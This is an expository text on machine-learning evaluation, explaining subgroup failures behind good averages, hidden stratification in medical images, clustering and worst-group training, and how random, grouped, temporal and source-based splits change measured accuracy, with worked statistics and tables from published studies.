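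Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models and their experiments only small networks. Memorizing can also harm composition if a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur with an unrelated one. An ordinary held-out test would miss both the benefit and the harm. If two features occur independently, each in one case out of 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 cases has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an example with both.

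## Failing subgroups behind a good average, from 2018

Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 cases in a test set belong to one group, and that the model gets 40 percent of this group and 5 percent of all other cases wrong. The total error is then 5.2 percent, compared with 5.0 percent if the model did as well on the group as on the other cases. The margin of error for the total is about 0.4 percentage points, so nobody could detect the failure from the total alone.

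A separate score for the group would reveal the problem, but only roughly. The usual 95 percent margin for an error rate p measured on n cases is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ),

which is 14 points here, so the group's true error could be anywhere from 26 to 54 percent. A perfect score would not settle much either. No failures in 50 cases still allows an error rate of nearly 6 percent, which is higher than the model's error on everyone else. Narrowing the margin from 14 points to 5 takes about 370 cases from the group, or a random test set of about 74,000.

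If a kind of case makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, the chance that 10,000 random cases include none of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. A tester would need about 30,000 random cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and a single case shows very little about an error rate.

### Error rates by sex and skin type

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ as part of larger face-analysis packages. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks for this task in their documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted error rates for each combination of sex and skin type, so they first checked whether existing collections of faces were suitable. They labeled the skin type of one photograph per person and found that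 79.6 percent of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had lighter skin, as did 86.2 percent in Adience, another benchmark. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A, or 4.4 percent, were darker-skinned women. With so few people, a measured error rate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

They therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because their populations differ widely in skin color. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of this set, or about 270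 people. These are the shares of each group that the programs misclassified, in percent:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women accounted for 61 to 72 percent of each program's mistakes. Breaking the results down by sex or skin type alone would have hidden part of the pattern. Face++ was about equally accurate on darker and lighter men, but its error rate was almost six times as high for darker women as for lighter women.

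The overall scores also depend on who is in the test set. If the error rates within each group stayed the same, a test set with IJB-A's mix of people would give Microsoft a total error of 2.2 percent, Face++ 3.3 percent and IBM 5.1 percent. Each figure is less than half of that company's total error on the portraits.

Picture quality might have explained the gaps, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but classifying all of them correctly still makes an error rate above about 11 percent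 unlikely for that group.

The study doesn't show that skin color itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that skin color may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were less common in the programs' training data, which the companies had not disclosed. The portraits showed neutral or smiling faces in fairly even lighting, so the researchers expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

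### Hidden stratification in medical images

Buolamwini and Gebru decided in advance which groups to compare, but a developer working with medical images may not know which groups matter. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor in different parts of the lung, and a model may miss one kind while doing well on the rest. *Hidden stratification* is the presence of unlabeled subgroups within a class on which a model performs very differently. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and measured the effect on several image collections.

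The first experiment used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader classes of five each, such as dolphins within marine mammals. The researchers trained a network on only the 20 broad labels, then checked its accuracy on each of the 100 narrower classes. The worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below its broad class. To estimate how much of the variation was due to chance, they shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and repeated the comparison. The variance in accuracy between the groups fell by 66 percent on average, so chance explains about a third of the original variance and real differences between the narrow classes explain the rest.

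To see what makes a subgroup fail, the researchers altered the training data for two narrow classes, dolphins and mountains. Removing 75 percent of the dolphin pictures lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78 to 64 percent, but accuracy on all marine mammals only from 69 to 65 percent. Removing the same share of mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90 to 71 percent, and on their broad class from 87 to 82 percent. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong broad label lowered accuracy on mountains nearly as much, to 73 percent. The same mislabeling lowered accuracy on dolphins by only 5 points, which could be chance, since there were only about 100 test pictures of each narrow class.

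They then examined three collections of X-rays in which a radiologist had labeled subgroups. *Sensitivity* in the table below is the share of fractures that the model detects. *AUC* is the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Measure | All positive cases | Subgroup |
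|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Fractures of the femoral neck | 13% | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| Hip fracture | Subtle fractures | 6% | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Metal implants | 11% | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Pneumothorax | With a chest drain | 80% | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pneumothorax | Without a chest drain | 20% | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 |

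The hip fracture model had an overall AUC of 0.994, which is excellent by ordinary standards. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of those were among the 81 fractures of the femoral neck. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant, although the subgroups' AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. Because the model missed so few fractures, the exact sizes of the differences in sensitivity are uncertain.

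The bone and joint images show that rarity isn't the only cause of failure. Metal implants were the rarest subgroup but the easiest to detect, because metal stands out on an X-ray. Degenerative joint disease was the most common, but its signs are subtle and its labels were poor. The radiologists who made the original labels marked only 60 percent of these cases as abnormal, compared with 92 percent of fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. They think this failure is unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

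### Chest drains and spurious correlations

The pneumothorax result is more worrying. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse and can kill if untreated. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The model came from a public reconstruction of a well-known system trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's positive predictions were correct 90 percent of the time in the group with drains and 60 percent in the group without.

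A *spurious correlation* is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the conditions that matter. Chest drains predict pneumothorax in hospital records because patients who have them are usually being treated for it. But a doctor needs the model most for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has found yet, and those patients have no drain. A program that recognized only drains would find 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in this test set but none of the untreated ones.

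A random split can't expose this problem because it puts about the same proportion of drains in the training and test sets, so relying on drains improves a model's score on both. The test result is a correct estimate for patients like those in the collection, most of whom had already been treated. Untreated patients matter most clinically, but they are the smaller group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect this pattern to be common in medicine, where serious conditions are usually rarer than mild ones.

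A later study found that such a failure is avoidable. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Oakden-Rayner was a co-author, and the corresponding author had an address at the company that makes the system. Three specialist radiologists labeled a test set of 2,557 X-ray examinations. The system's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and other central organs to one side. The researchers compared these figures with results for patients without drains, without fractures, without air under the skin, and X-rayed lying or half sitting instead of upright. The AUC was not lower by more than 0.05, the limit they had set, in any of these groups.

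That limit is generous for such an accurate system, because a fall in AUC from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. The test data also came from the same population as the training data. Still, the result is very different from the drop of 0.10 in the earlier study. Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels, which included a separate category for drains. In support, they note that the system lost the most accuracy on patients who were not upright, the only one of the four groups that the labels didn't cover. They call this evidence circumstantial, because a pneumothorax is also harder to see in that position.

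### Unreported, unlabeled and absent groups

The remedy for these failures depends on whether the test set has labels for the group that nobody used in reporting the results, includes the group without labels, or doesn't include it at all.

Reporting results by group is enough when the labels exist and the group is large, but researchers haven't always done it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a prominent 2017 study of skin cancer detection that had images labelled with more than 2,000 diagnoses but presented results only for the top-level categories. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking relevant groups within a test set, such as patients of different ethnicities or images from different scanners. It adds that the US Food and Drug Administration requires evaluation by subgroup for approval.

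If the group has labels but few members, a tester can *oversample* it, which means including more of its cases than random sampling would. In the opening example, suppose the tester collects 1,000 cases from the rare group and 9,000 from everyone else. The margin for the group's error shrinks from 14 points to 3. The raw error on this test set would be 8.5 percent, because the rare group now makes up a tenth of it. Weighting the two groups' errors by their true shares, 0.5 and 99.5 percent, brings the total back to 5.2 percent, with a margin hardly any wider than before. The tester must know the true shares and be able to find members of the group without first testing everyone. Gender Shades oversampled by choosing parliaments with many darker-skinned women, though it reported results for its own mix of people instead of reweighting them.

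Generating artificial test cases takes less effort than finding real ones. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, use the real test set to train a generative model, a program that produces new examples resembling its training data. They then generate many cases from a chosen group and measure the accuracy of the model being evaluated on those cases. Because the generator may be wrong, they train several independently and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Their method is mainly for tables of data, such as medical or credit records, where columns like age and ethnicity define the groups.

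The generator learns only from the test cases, but it can still help with a small group because those cases include people outside the group. If income depends on education in much the same way for older Black people as for others, for example, then data on others improve the artificial cases. Van Breugel and colleagues report more accurate estimates for small groups than real test data alone provided. They also warn that an imperfect generator can add errors. The method is least reliable when a rare group follows a different rule from everyone else, which is also when a model is especially likely to fail on that group. A generator that hasn't learned the difference will produce cases that follow the common rule, and the artificial test may give a misleadingly good score.

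None of these methods works on a group that nobody has labeled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find one. In *schema completion*, experts list the subgroups in advance and label the test set with them, as the radiologist did for hip fractures. This makes results comparable across studies, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the experts may leave out an important subgroup. New treatments and diseases can also make the list obsolete. In *error auditing*, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the chest drain problem was found. Auditing takes less work and can reveal groups nobody had thought of, but the expert may overlook a pattern, especially one that involves only a few cases. The third way is to have a computer search for groups.

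Only new data can help with a group that is missing from the test set. An audit or automatic search can't find cases that aren't there, and generated examples would only be guesses at what such cases look like. Collecting more data at random is slow. If a kind of case occurs once in 10,000, getting the 370 examples needed for a 5-point margin would take about 3.7 million random cases. Someone who knows where the cases occur can collect them far more efficiently, for example from a clinic that specializes in a rare disease. But this works only for kinds of case that somebody has thought of, which may leave out much of Feldman's long tail.

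### Finding groups by clustering

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), developed one of the best-known automatic methods, which they call GEORGE. It doesn't require any labels for the subgroups:

1. Train a network in the usual way on the broad labels, such as "benign" and "malignant".
2. For each example, record the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. These are a few hundred or thousand numbers, often called features, from which the last layer computes the answer.
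3. Compress these numbers into a few dimensions with a standard technique called UMAP.
4. Within each broad class, sort the examples into clusters that are close together in this compressed space. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically, using a score that is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
5. Split the clusters further to find small groups that the first pass missed, and keep only the new clusters that are clearly separate.
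6. Measure the model's accuracy on each cluster. If the worst cluster is far below the average, there may be a hidden subgroup.

The network's own features are a good place to look for failing subgroups, because the last layer computes its answer from these features alone. Two groups with identical features would get identical answers, so if one subgroup of a class has a higher error rate than another, their features must differ. The larger the gap in accuracy, the more they must differ.

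However, this doesn't guarantee that clustering will find the difference. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how an image was taken. By the argument above, a failing group must still leave some trace in the features, but the trace may only be that its examples are closer to the boundary between the classes, mixed with unrelated difficult cases.

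Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tested a simpler form of clustering on groups they already knew about, with mixed results. They compared the clusters with the highest and lowest error rates. In the chest X-rays, 17 percent of the pneumothoraces in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84 percent in the low-error cluster, so a person looking at both would probably have noticed the difference. In the bone and joint images, the two clusters had almost equal shares of degenerative disease, 12 and 8 percent, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

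Sohoni and colleagues tested their method on Waterbirds, a dataset built with a spurious correlation. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95 percent of each kind appear against the matching background. One cluster contained 95 percent of the water birds shown on land, but these made up only 15 percent of the cluster, so its accuracy mostly reflected accuracy on other birds. They also used a version of MNIST with most of the 8s missing, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from the others. There, 8s made up 81 percent of the best cluster.

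The most convincing result came from skin lesion photographs, because the method found groups that nobody had specified in advance. About half of the benign images contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify. The clustering separated images with and without patches almost perfectly. In 60 percent of runs, it also divided the images without patches into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77 percent of the lesions in one cluster and less than 7 percent in the other. The model's AUC was 0.956 overall but only 0.872 for the lesions that required a biopsy. A clinic that relied on the overall figure would miss more cancers than it expected among the lesions that doctors also find hardest to judge.

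### Training for worst-group accuracy

Once groups are known, an engineer can train a model to do better on the weakest one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, over all n examples:

(1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ).

Training for worst-group accuracy computes the average loss separately for each group g, with its n_g examples, and minimizes the largest of these averages:

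max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ over i in g of loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ).

The usual algorithm, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), repeatedly shifts weight toward the groups with the highest current loss. A group of 50 examples can then influence the model as much as one of 5,000. Sohoni and colleagues analyze a simple case with a rare subgroup in each of two classes. As the rare subgroups become rarer, a model trained the ordinary way gets almost all of their cases wrong, while one trained with group DRO gets almost all of them right. They attribute this failure to imbalance and distinguish it from inherent hardness, where a group closely resembles another class and no reweighting can remove the resulting errors.

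The second half of their method retrains the network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then overall accuracy, in percent. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognize blond hair, and only 6 percent of the blond people are men.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Group DRO with discovered groups | Group DRO with true groups |
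|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 / 97.2 | 76.2 / 95.5 | 90.7 / 92.0 |
| MNIST with few 8s | 93.9 / 98.2 | 95.7 / 97.9 | 96.8 / 98.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 95.7 | 52.4 / 94.8 | 85.9 / 93.6 |

The discovered groups helped in all three cases, but the true labels helped much more on Waterbirds and CelebA. When the researchers clustered CelebA with features from a network pretrained on a huge collection of other images, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0 percent, as good as with the true labels. The same change worsened the results on Waterbirds. An engineer without group labels would have trouble knowing which features to use.

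The table also shows that improving the worst group lowered overall performance. On Waterbirds, training for the worst group with the true groups raised its accuracy by 27 points but lowered overall accuracy by 5, so a ranking by overall accuracy would put this model last. The gain was much smaller on the skin lesions, where finding the group was more useful than retraining on it. The AUC for lesions that needed a biopsy rose only from 0.872 to 0.881, a gain about the size of the uncertainty in the figures, while the overall AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.935.

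Reweighting the groups has little effect on a large network that has memorized every training example, because its training loss is already close to zero for every group. For reweighting to help, engineers usually have to limit how closely the network fits its training data.

Simpler methods change the training data instead of the loss. Engineers can repeat examples from rare groups, drop some from common ones, or retrain only the last layer of a finished network on a small balanced set. They usually aim for equal numbers from each group, which can be expensive or impossible to collect. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether equal numbers are necessary. They calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for thousands of mixes of four groups, in a theoretical model where each group's features follow a bell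 curve. Averaged equally over the groups, accuracy was 92.1 percent with a balanced mix and at least 91.8 percent for the best tenth of all mixes, many of them far from balanced. They report similar results in experiments with images and text. A developer who can't collect equal numbers may therefore lose very little accuracy by using a good unequal mix, but finding one still requires group labels.

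*Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that worst-group training methods assume that developers know the groups or can approximate them, but the failures that matter clinically don't always match the information in patients' records.

### Real groups and chance findings

The more groups a tester examines, the more likely some are to look bad by chance. Suppose a model has the same 5 percent error rate on every kind of case, and someone divides 10,000 test cases at random into 200 groups of 50. Each group would be expected to have 2.5 errors, but there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one will have seven or more, an apparent error rate of at least 14 percent.

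An automatic search can make this worse, because it isn't limited to 200 groups. In the extreme case, a program free to choose any 50 test cases would pick 50 of the roughly 500 errors and report a group with a 100 percent error rate. A group is only informative if something other than the errors defines it. Sohoni and colleagues therefore look for clusters in the features. They warn that asking for too many clusters still produces spurious ones, which make estimates of worst-group accuracy unstable and too pessimistic.

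Large failures are much easier to distinguish from chance. In the opening example, the model got 20 of 50 cases wrong. If its true error rate on that group were 5 percent, the chance of 20 or more errors would be about one in ten trillion, so the result would be convincing even after a search through millions of groups fixed in advance. The risk of mistaking chance for a real failure is mainly with moderate gaps in small groups.

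A tester can correct for the number of groups examined by applying a stricter standard to each one. Seah and colleagues made eight comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.05/8, or 0.00625, instead of the usual 0.05. Even after this correction, their system appeared to do significantly better on tension pneumothorax when there was no drain. They doubted this result because the test set contained only 49 such cases, and a few unusual ones could have produced it.

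Even when a performance gap between groups is not due to chance, its cause can be misidentified because groups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model for finding abnormalities in breast X-rays and accounted for the relationships among race, age, breast density and type of abnormality. Missed abnormalities were then significantly associated with distortion of the breast tissue, but not with race or breast density. A table with a separate row for each group could have suggested the wrong cause, and collecting more images of the wrong group might not have fixed the problem.

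Discovered groups can also be real but include too many examples from other groups to show how bad a failure is. After Sohoni and colleagues retrained their network on Waterbirds, it was 93.5 percent accurate on the worst cluster but only 76.2 percent accurate on the worst true group. The two figures were within two points of each other when they left out a reweighting of the test images, so the estimate depended heavily on the evaluation setup. On average across their datasets, the worst cluster was still a much better guide to worst-group accuracy than the overall score. They needed the true group labels to make this comparison, and a user of the method would not have them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues left open whether automatic clusters would be useful in practice, and thought that slow, methodical human review might remain necessary.

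The most direct check is to find the group in one part of the data and measure its error in another. A 14 percent error rate that arose by chance will usually fall back toward 5 percent on new cases, while a real failure will persist. Splitting the data this way makes the error estimate for a rare group less precise. If a tester uses half of the 50 cases in the opening example to find the group and the other half to confirm the failure, the margin of error grows from 14 points to 19.

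## Splits by group, time or source instead of at random, from 2018

A random split gives a good estimate of error on more cases from the same source, but it puts any quirks of the data in both the training and test sets. If a hospital's records contain several X-rays of each patient, for example, most patients in the test set will also be in the training set. A high score then doesn't show that the model will work on new patients.

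### Near-copies on both sides

*Leakage* is information about the test examples that reaches the model through the training data or the preparation of the data. One example is a test question that appears in a language model's web training data. An engineer can also cause leakage before the split by using the whole dataset to choose the measurements that best predict the labels, because the test labels then help to build the model. Leakage between related cases is easier to miss because it can happen even when no example is in both sets.

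Suppose a collection has 4,000 X-rays, four from each of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have a disease, and all four X-rays of a patient have the same label. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new X-ray the label of the most similar training image. As an extreme case, assume that X-rays of the same person are always more similar to each other than to anyone else's, and that similarity between different people is unrelated to the disease. The classifier can then match X-rays from the same patient but has learned nothing about the disease.

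If an engineer puts 20 percent of the X-rays in the test set at random, the training set has no X-ray of a test patient only when the patient's other three X-rays are also in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The model guesses in those cases and is right in the other 99.2 percent, so its expected accuracy is 99.6 percent. In a *grouped split*, the engineer instead assigns whole patients, 800 to training and 200 to testing. The most similar training image then always shows someone else, so the expected accuracy is 50 percent.

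Both figures are correct, but for different populations. The first is the accuracy on further X-rays of people who are nearly all in the training data, and the second is the accuracy on new people. For a less extreme model, let a_known be its accuracy on people in the training data, a_new its accuracy on everyone else, and r the share of cases that show known people. Its overall accuracy is

r · a_known + (1 − r) · a_new.

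In this example, r, the share of cases that come from known patients, is 0.992 under the random split and 0 under the grouped one. In practice, r depends on how many patients come back. If a model is correct on 95 percent of cases from known patients and 80 percent of cases from new ones, its measured accuracy is 94.9 percent under the random split and 80 percent under the grouped split. In a clinic where 30 percent of cases come from known patients, its true accuracy is 84.5 percent.

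Observations close together in time can be near-copies too. A *temporal split* puts everything before a certain date in the training set and later cases in the test set. Labels can still carry information across that date. If the label for each day is whether a share price rises over the next two days, the labels of the last two training days depend on prices from the test period. Analysts therefore remove those days, which they call purging. In cross-validation, some of the training data come after the test period. Analysts often leave a gap there as well, called an embargo, because the effects of events in the test period may persist. With 1,000 observations and a 5 percent embargo, they leave out the 50 observations after the test period.

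A *leave-one-source-out* split holds back all the data from one hospital, company or data set, and the tester repeats this for each source. This is the strictest of the three splits because it also keeps traits specific to one source, including ones nobody has noticed, from appearing in both the training and test data.

### Pneumonia detection within and across hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that keeping patients apart may not be enough. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. The NIH images were the CXR14 collection, in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later studied chest drains. Zech and colleagues trained networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or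 both, and never put images of the same patient in both the training and the test set. They used the Indiana images only for testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

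Each network trained at one of the two hospitals did significantly worse at the other. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but that could be due to chance, since only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana, a significant drop even with so few cases.

This network scored higher on the pooled images than on either part alone (0.733 and 0.805) because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. In the pooled test set, about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 percent of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If ties count as half, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC equal to the average of these two shares,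 or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The researchers trained one to do this, and it misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image, without the token.

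To test whether pneumonia networks rely on such differences, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5 percent of each cohort. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 percent, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the pooled test set but only 0.641 in Indiana. Across the five cohorts, the ranking by pooled score was the reverse of the ranking in Indiana, so choosing the network with the best pooled score would have meant choosing the worst one for Indiana. However, the Indiana scores are too imprecise to be sure of the exact order.

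This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the comparison between hospitals, because the hospitals also differed in their labels. The program that labeled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from different definitions of pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so the results do not show that pooling the original data was a mistake. Its AUC there was still far below the 0.931 it reached on its own test set.

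Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent). Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data set but 0.67 on a second one from the same institution. The second collection ran eleven months longer, but the two overlapped for most of a year, so the passage of time alone can't explain the drop.

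### Standard, random and biased splits of text

Language researchers have often used a *standard split*, a fixed division of a data set that lets them compare results. In part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the usual data are Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank. Sections 0 to 18 are for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that years of work on this division had produced some improvements specific to it. They retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018, first on the standard split and then on 20 random ones.

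On the standard split, the taggers had accuracies from 96.5 to 97.7 percent and ranked in the published order. Most of the differences between neighbours in the ranking also held up on the random splits, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not. The Stanford tagger had beaten LAPOS by 0.13 points, a statistically significant difference, but was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits. On a version of the articles with revised labels, it was significantly better on none and did worse than LAPOS on 14. Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter standard of significance for the repeated tests, but this can't explain the 14 splits on which the order was reversed. They recommended random splits for comparing systems.

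Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits, probably because Gorman and Bedrick divided the articles sentence by sentence. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set. Splitting at random by sentence would usually put parts of that article in both the training and test sets.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues argued that random splits of an annotated collection overestimate how well a system will work on new text, which is what users want it to do. On seven language tasks, they compared results on different splits with results on a new sample of similar text. For the tagger, the new sample was news from the Chinese agency Xinhua; for other tasks, it was different books, a later day's tweets or a later year's headlines. One of their biased splits put the longest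 sentences in the test set. Another, which they call adversarial, picked a random sentence and put its nearest neighbours in the test set, to make the training and test sets as different as possible. The table gives the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the model eliminated. It omits the translation quality task, which used a different measure.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
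|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Detecting swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Writing headlines | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Predicting emojis | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| Classifying news | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The biased splits came closer on average, but the split by length still overestimated performance on five tasks and the adversarial split on four. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independently collected test sets, and recommend biased splits only when such test sets aren't available.

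This comparison is a little unfair to random splits, because an estimate of accuracy on the Wall Street Journal isn't wrong just because accuracy on Xinhua is lower. Søgaard and colleagues did try to choose similar text. A simple classifier could tell the Penn Treebank's development sentences from its test sentences with 64 percent accuracy, and from the Xinhua sentences with 69 percent. They acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result.

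The choice of split also affected which model scored higher. Removing a layer that makes the tagger consider neighbouring tags together lowered its score on the random splits from 96.2 to 95.2 percent, but raised its score on Xinhua from 92.7 to 93.0 percent. A researcher who relied on random splits would have kept the layer, even though it made the tagger slightly worse on another agency's news.

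The two sides were partly answering different questions. Repeated random splits can show whether one tagger reliably beats another on articles like those in the collection, but measuring how well either works elsewhere requires new text. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and concluded that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Søgaard also co-wrote the earlier criticism of random splits.

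### Leaving out whole sources

A change of news agency or hospital is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it is later used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a shared benchmark of shifts that arise in practice, such as a change of hospital. It lets researchers compare methods on the same shifts instead of each choosing their own.

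*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites WILDS as a precedent for leaving out one source at a time and applies the method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. The study used about 105,000 prompts, nearly half of them malicious, from 18 data sets. A linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where the training and test folds contain examples from the same data sets. When Fomin left out each data set in turn and tested on it, the AUC for all the predictions together was 0.912, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs was 22 times as high. Six of the data sets have official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997, so a fixed test set did not reveal the drop when it came from the same source as the training data.

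As with the hospitals, recognizing the source was often enough to predict the label. Six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, and a separate classifier could identify which data set a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. This explains only part of the gap, since data sets that contain both kinds of prompt also showed one. On the six data sets with official test sets, leaving the whole data set out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

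Part of the drop in AUC may come from combining the scores of separately trained classifiers, since those scores may not be on the same scale. The study is also a workshop paper by a single author at a security company. But AUC dropped with all four of the main language models Fomin tested, by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

### Shared rules and shared phrases

A test example can be absent from the training data and still require only rules that the training data contains. Adding two-digit numbers by hand takes 200 small rules, each of which turns two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 into a result digit and a new carry. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) split the 10,000 possible two-digit sums at random, with 80 percent for training. A program that collected the rules from the training sums and looked them up got every test sum right. It was almost certain to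 succeed, because even the least common rule occurs in 45 sums, and the chance that all 45 end up in the test set is about 0.2⁴⁵, or less than 1 in 10³¹. When Shintani instead kept certain pairs of final digits out of the training set, the same program got every test sum wrong.

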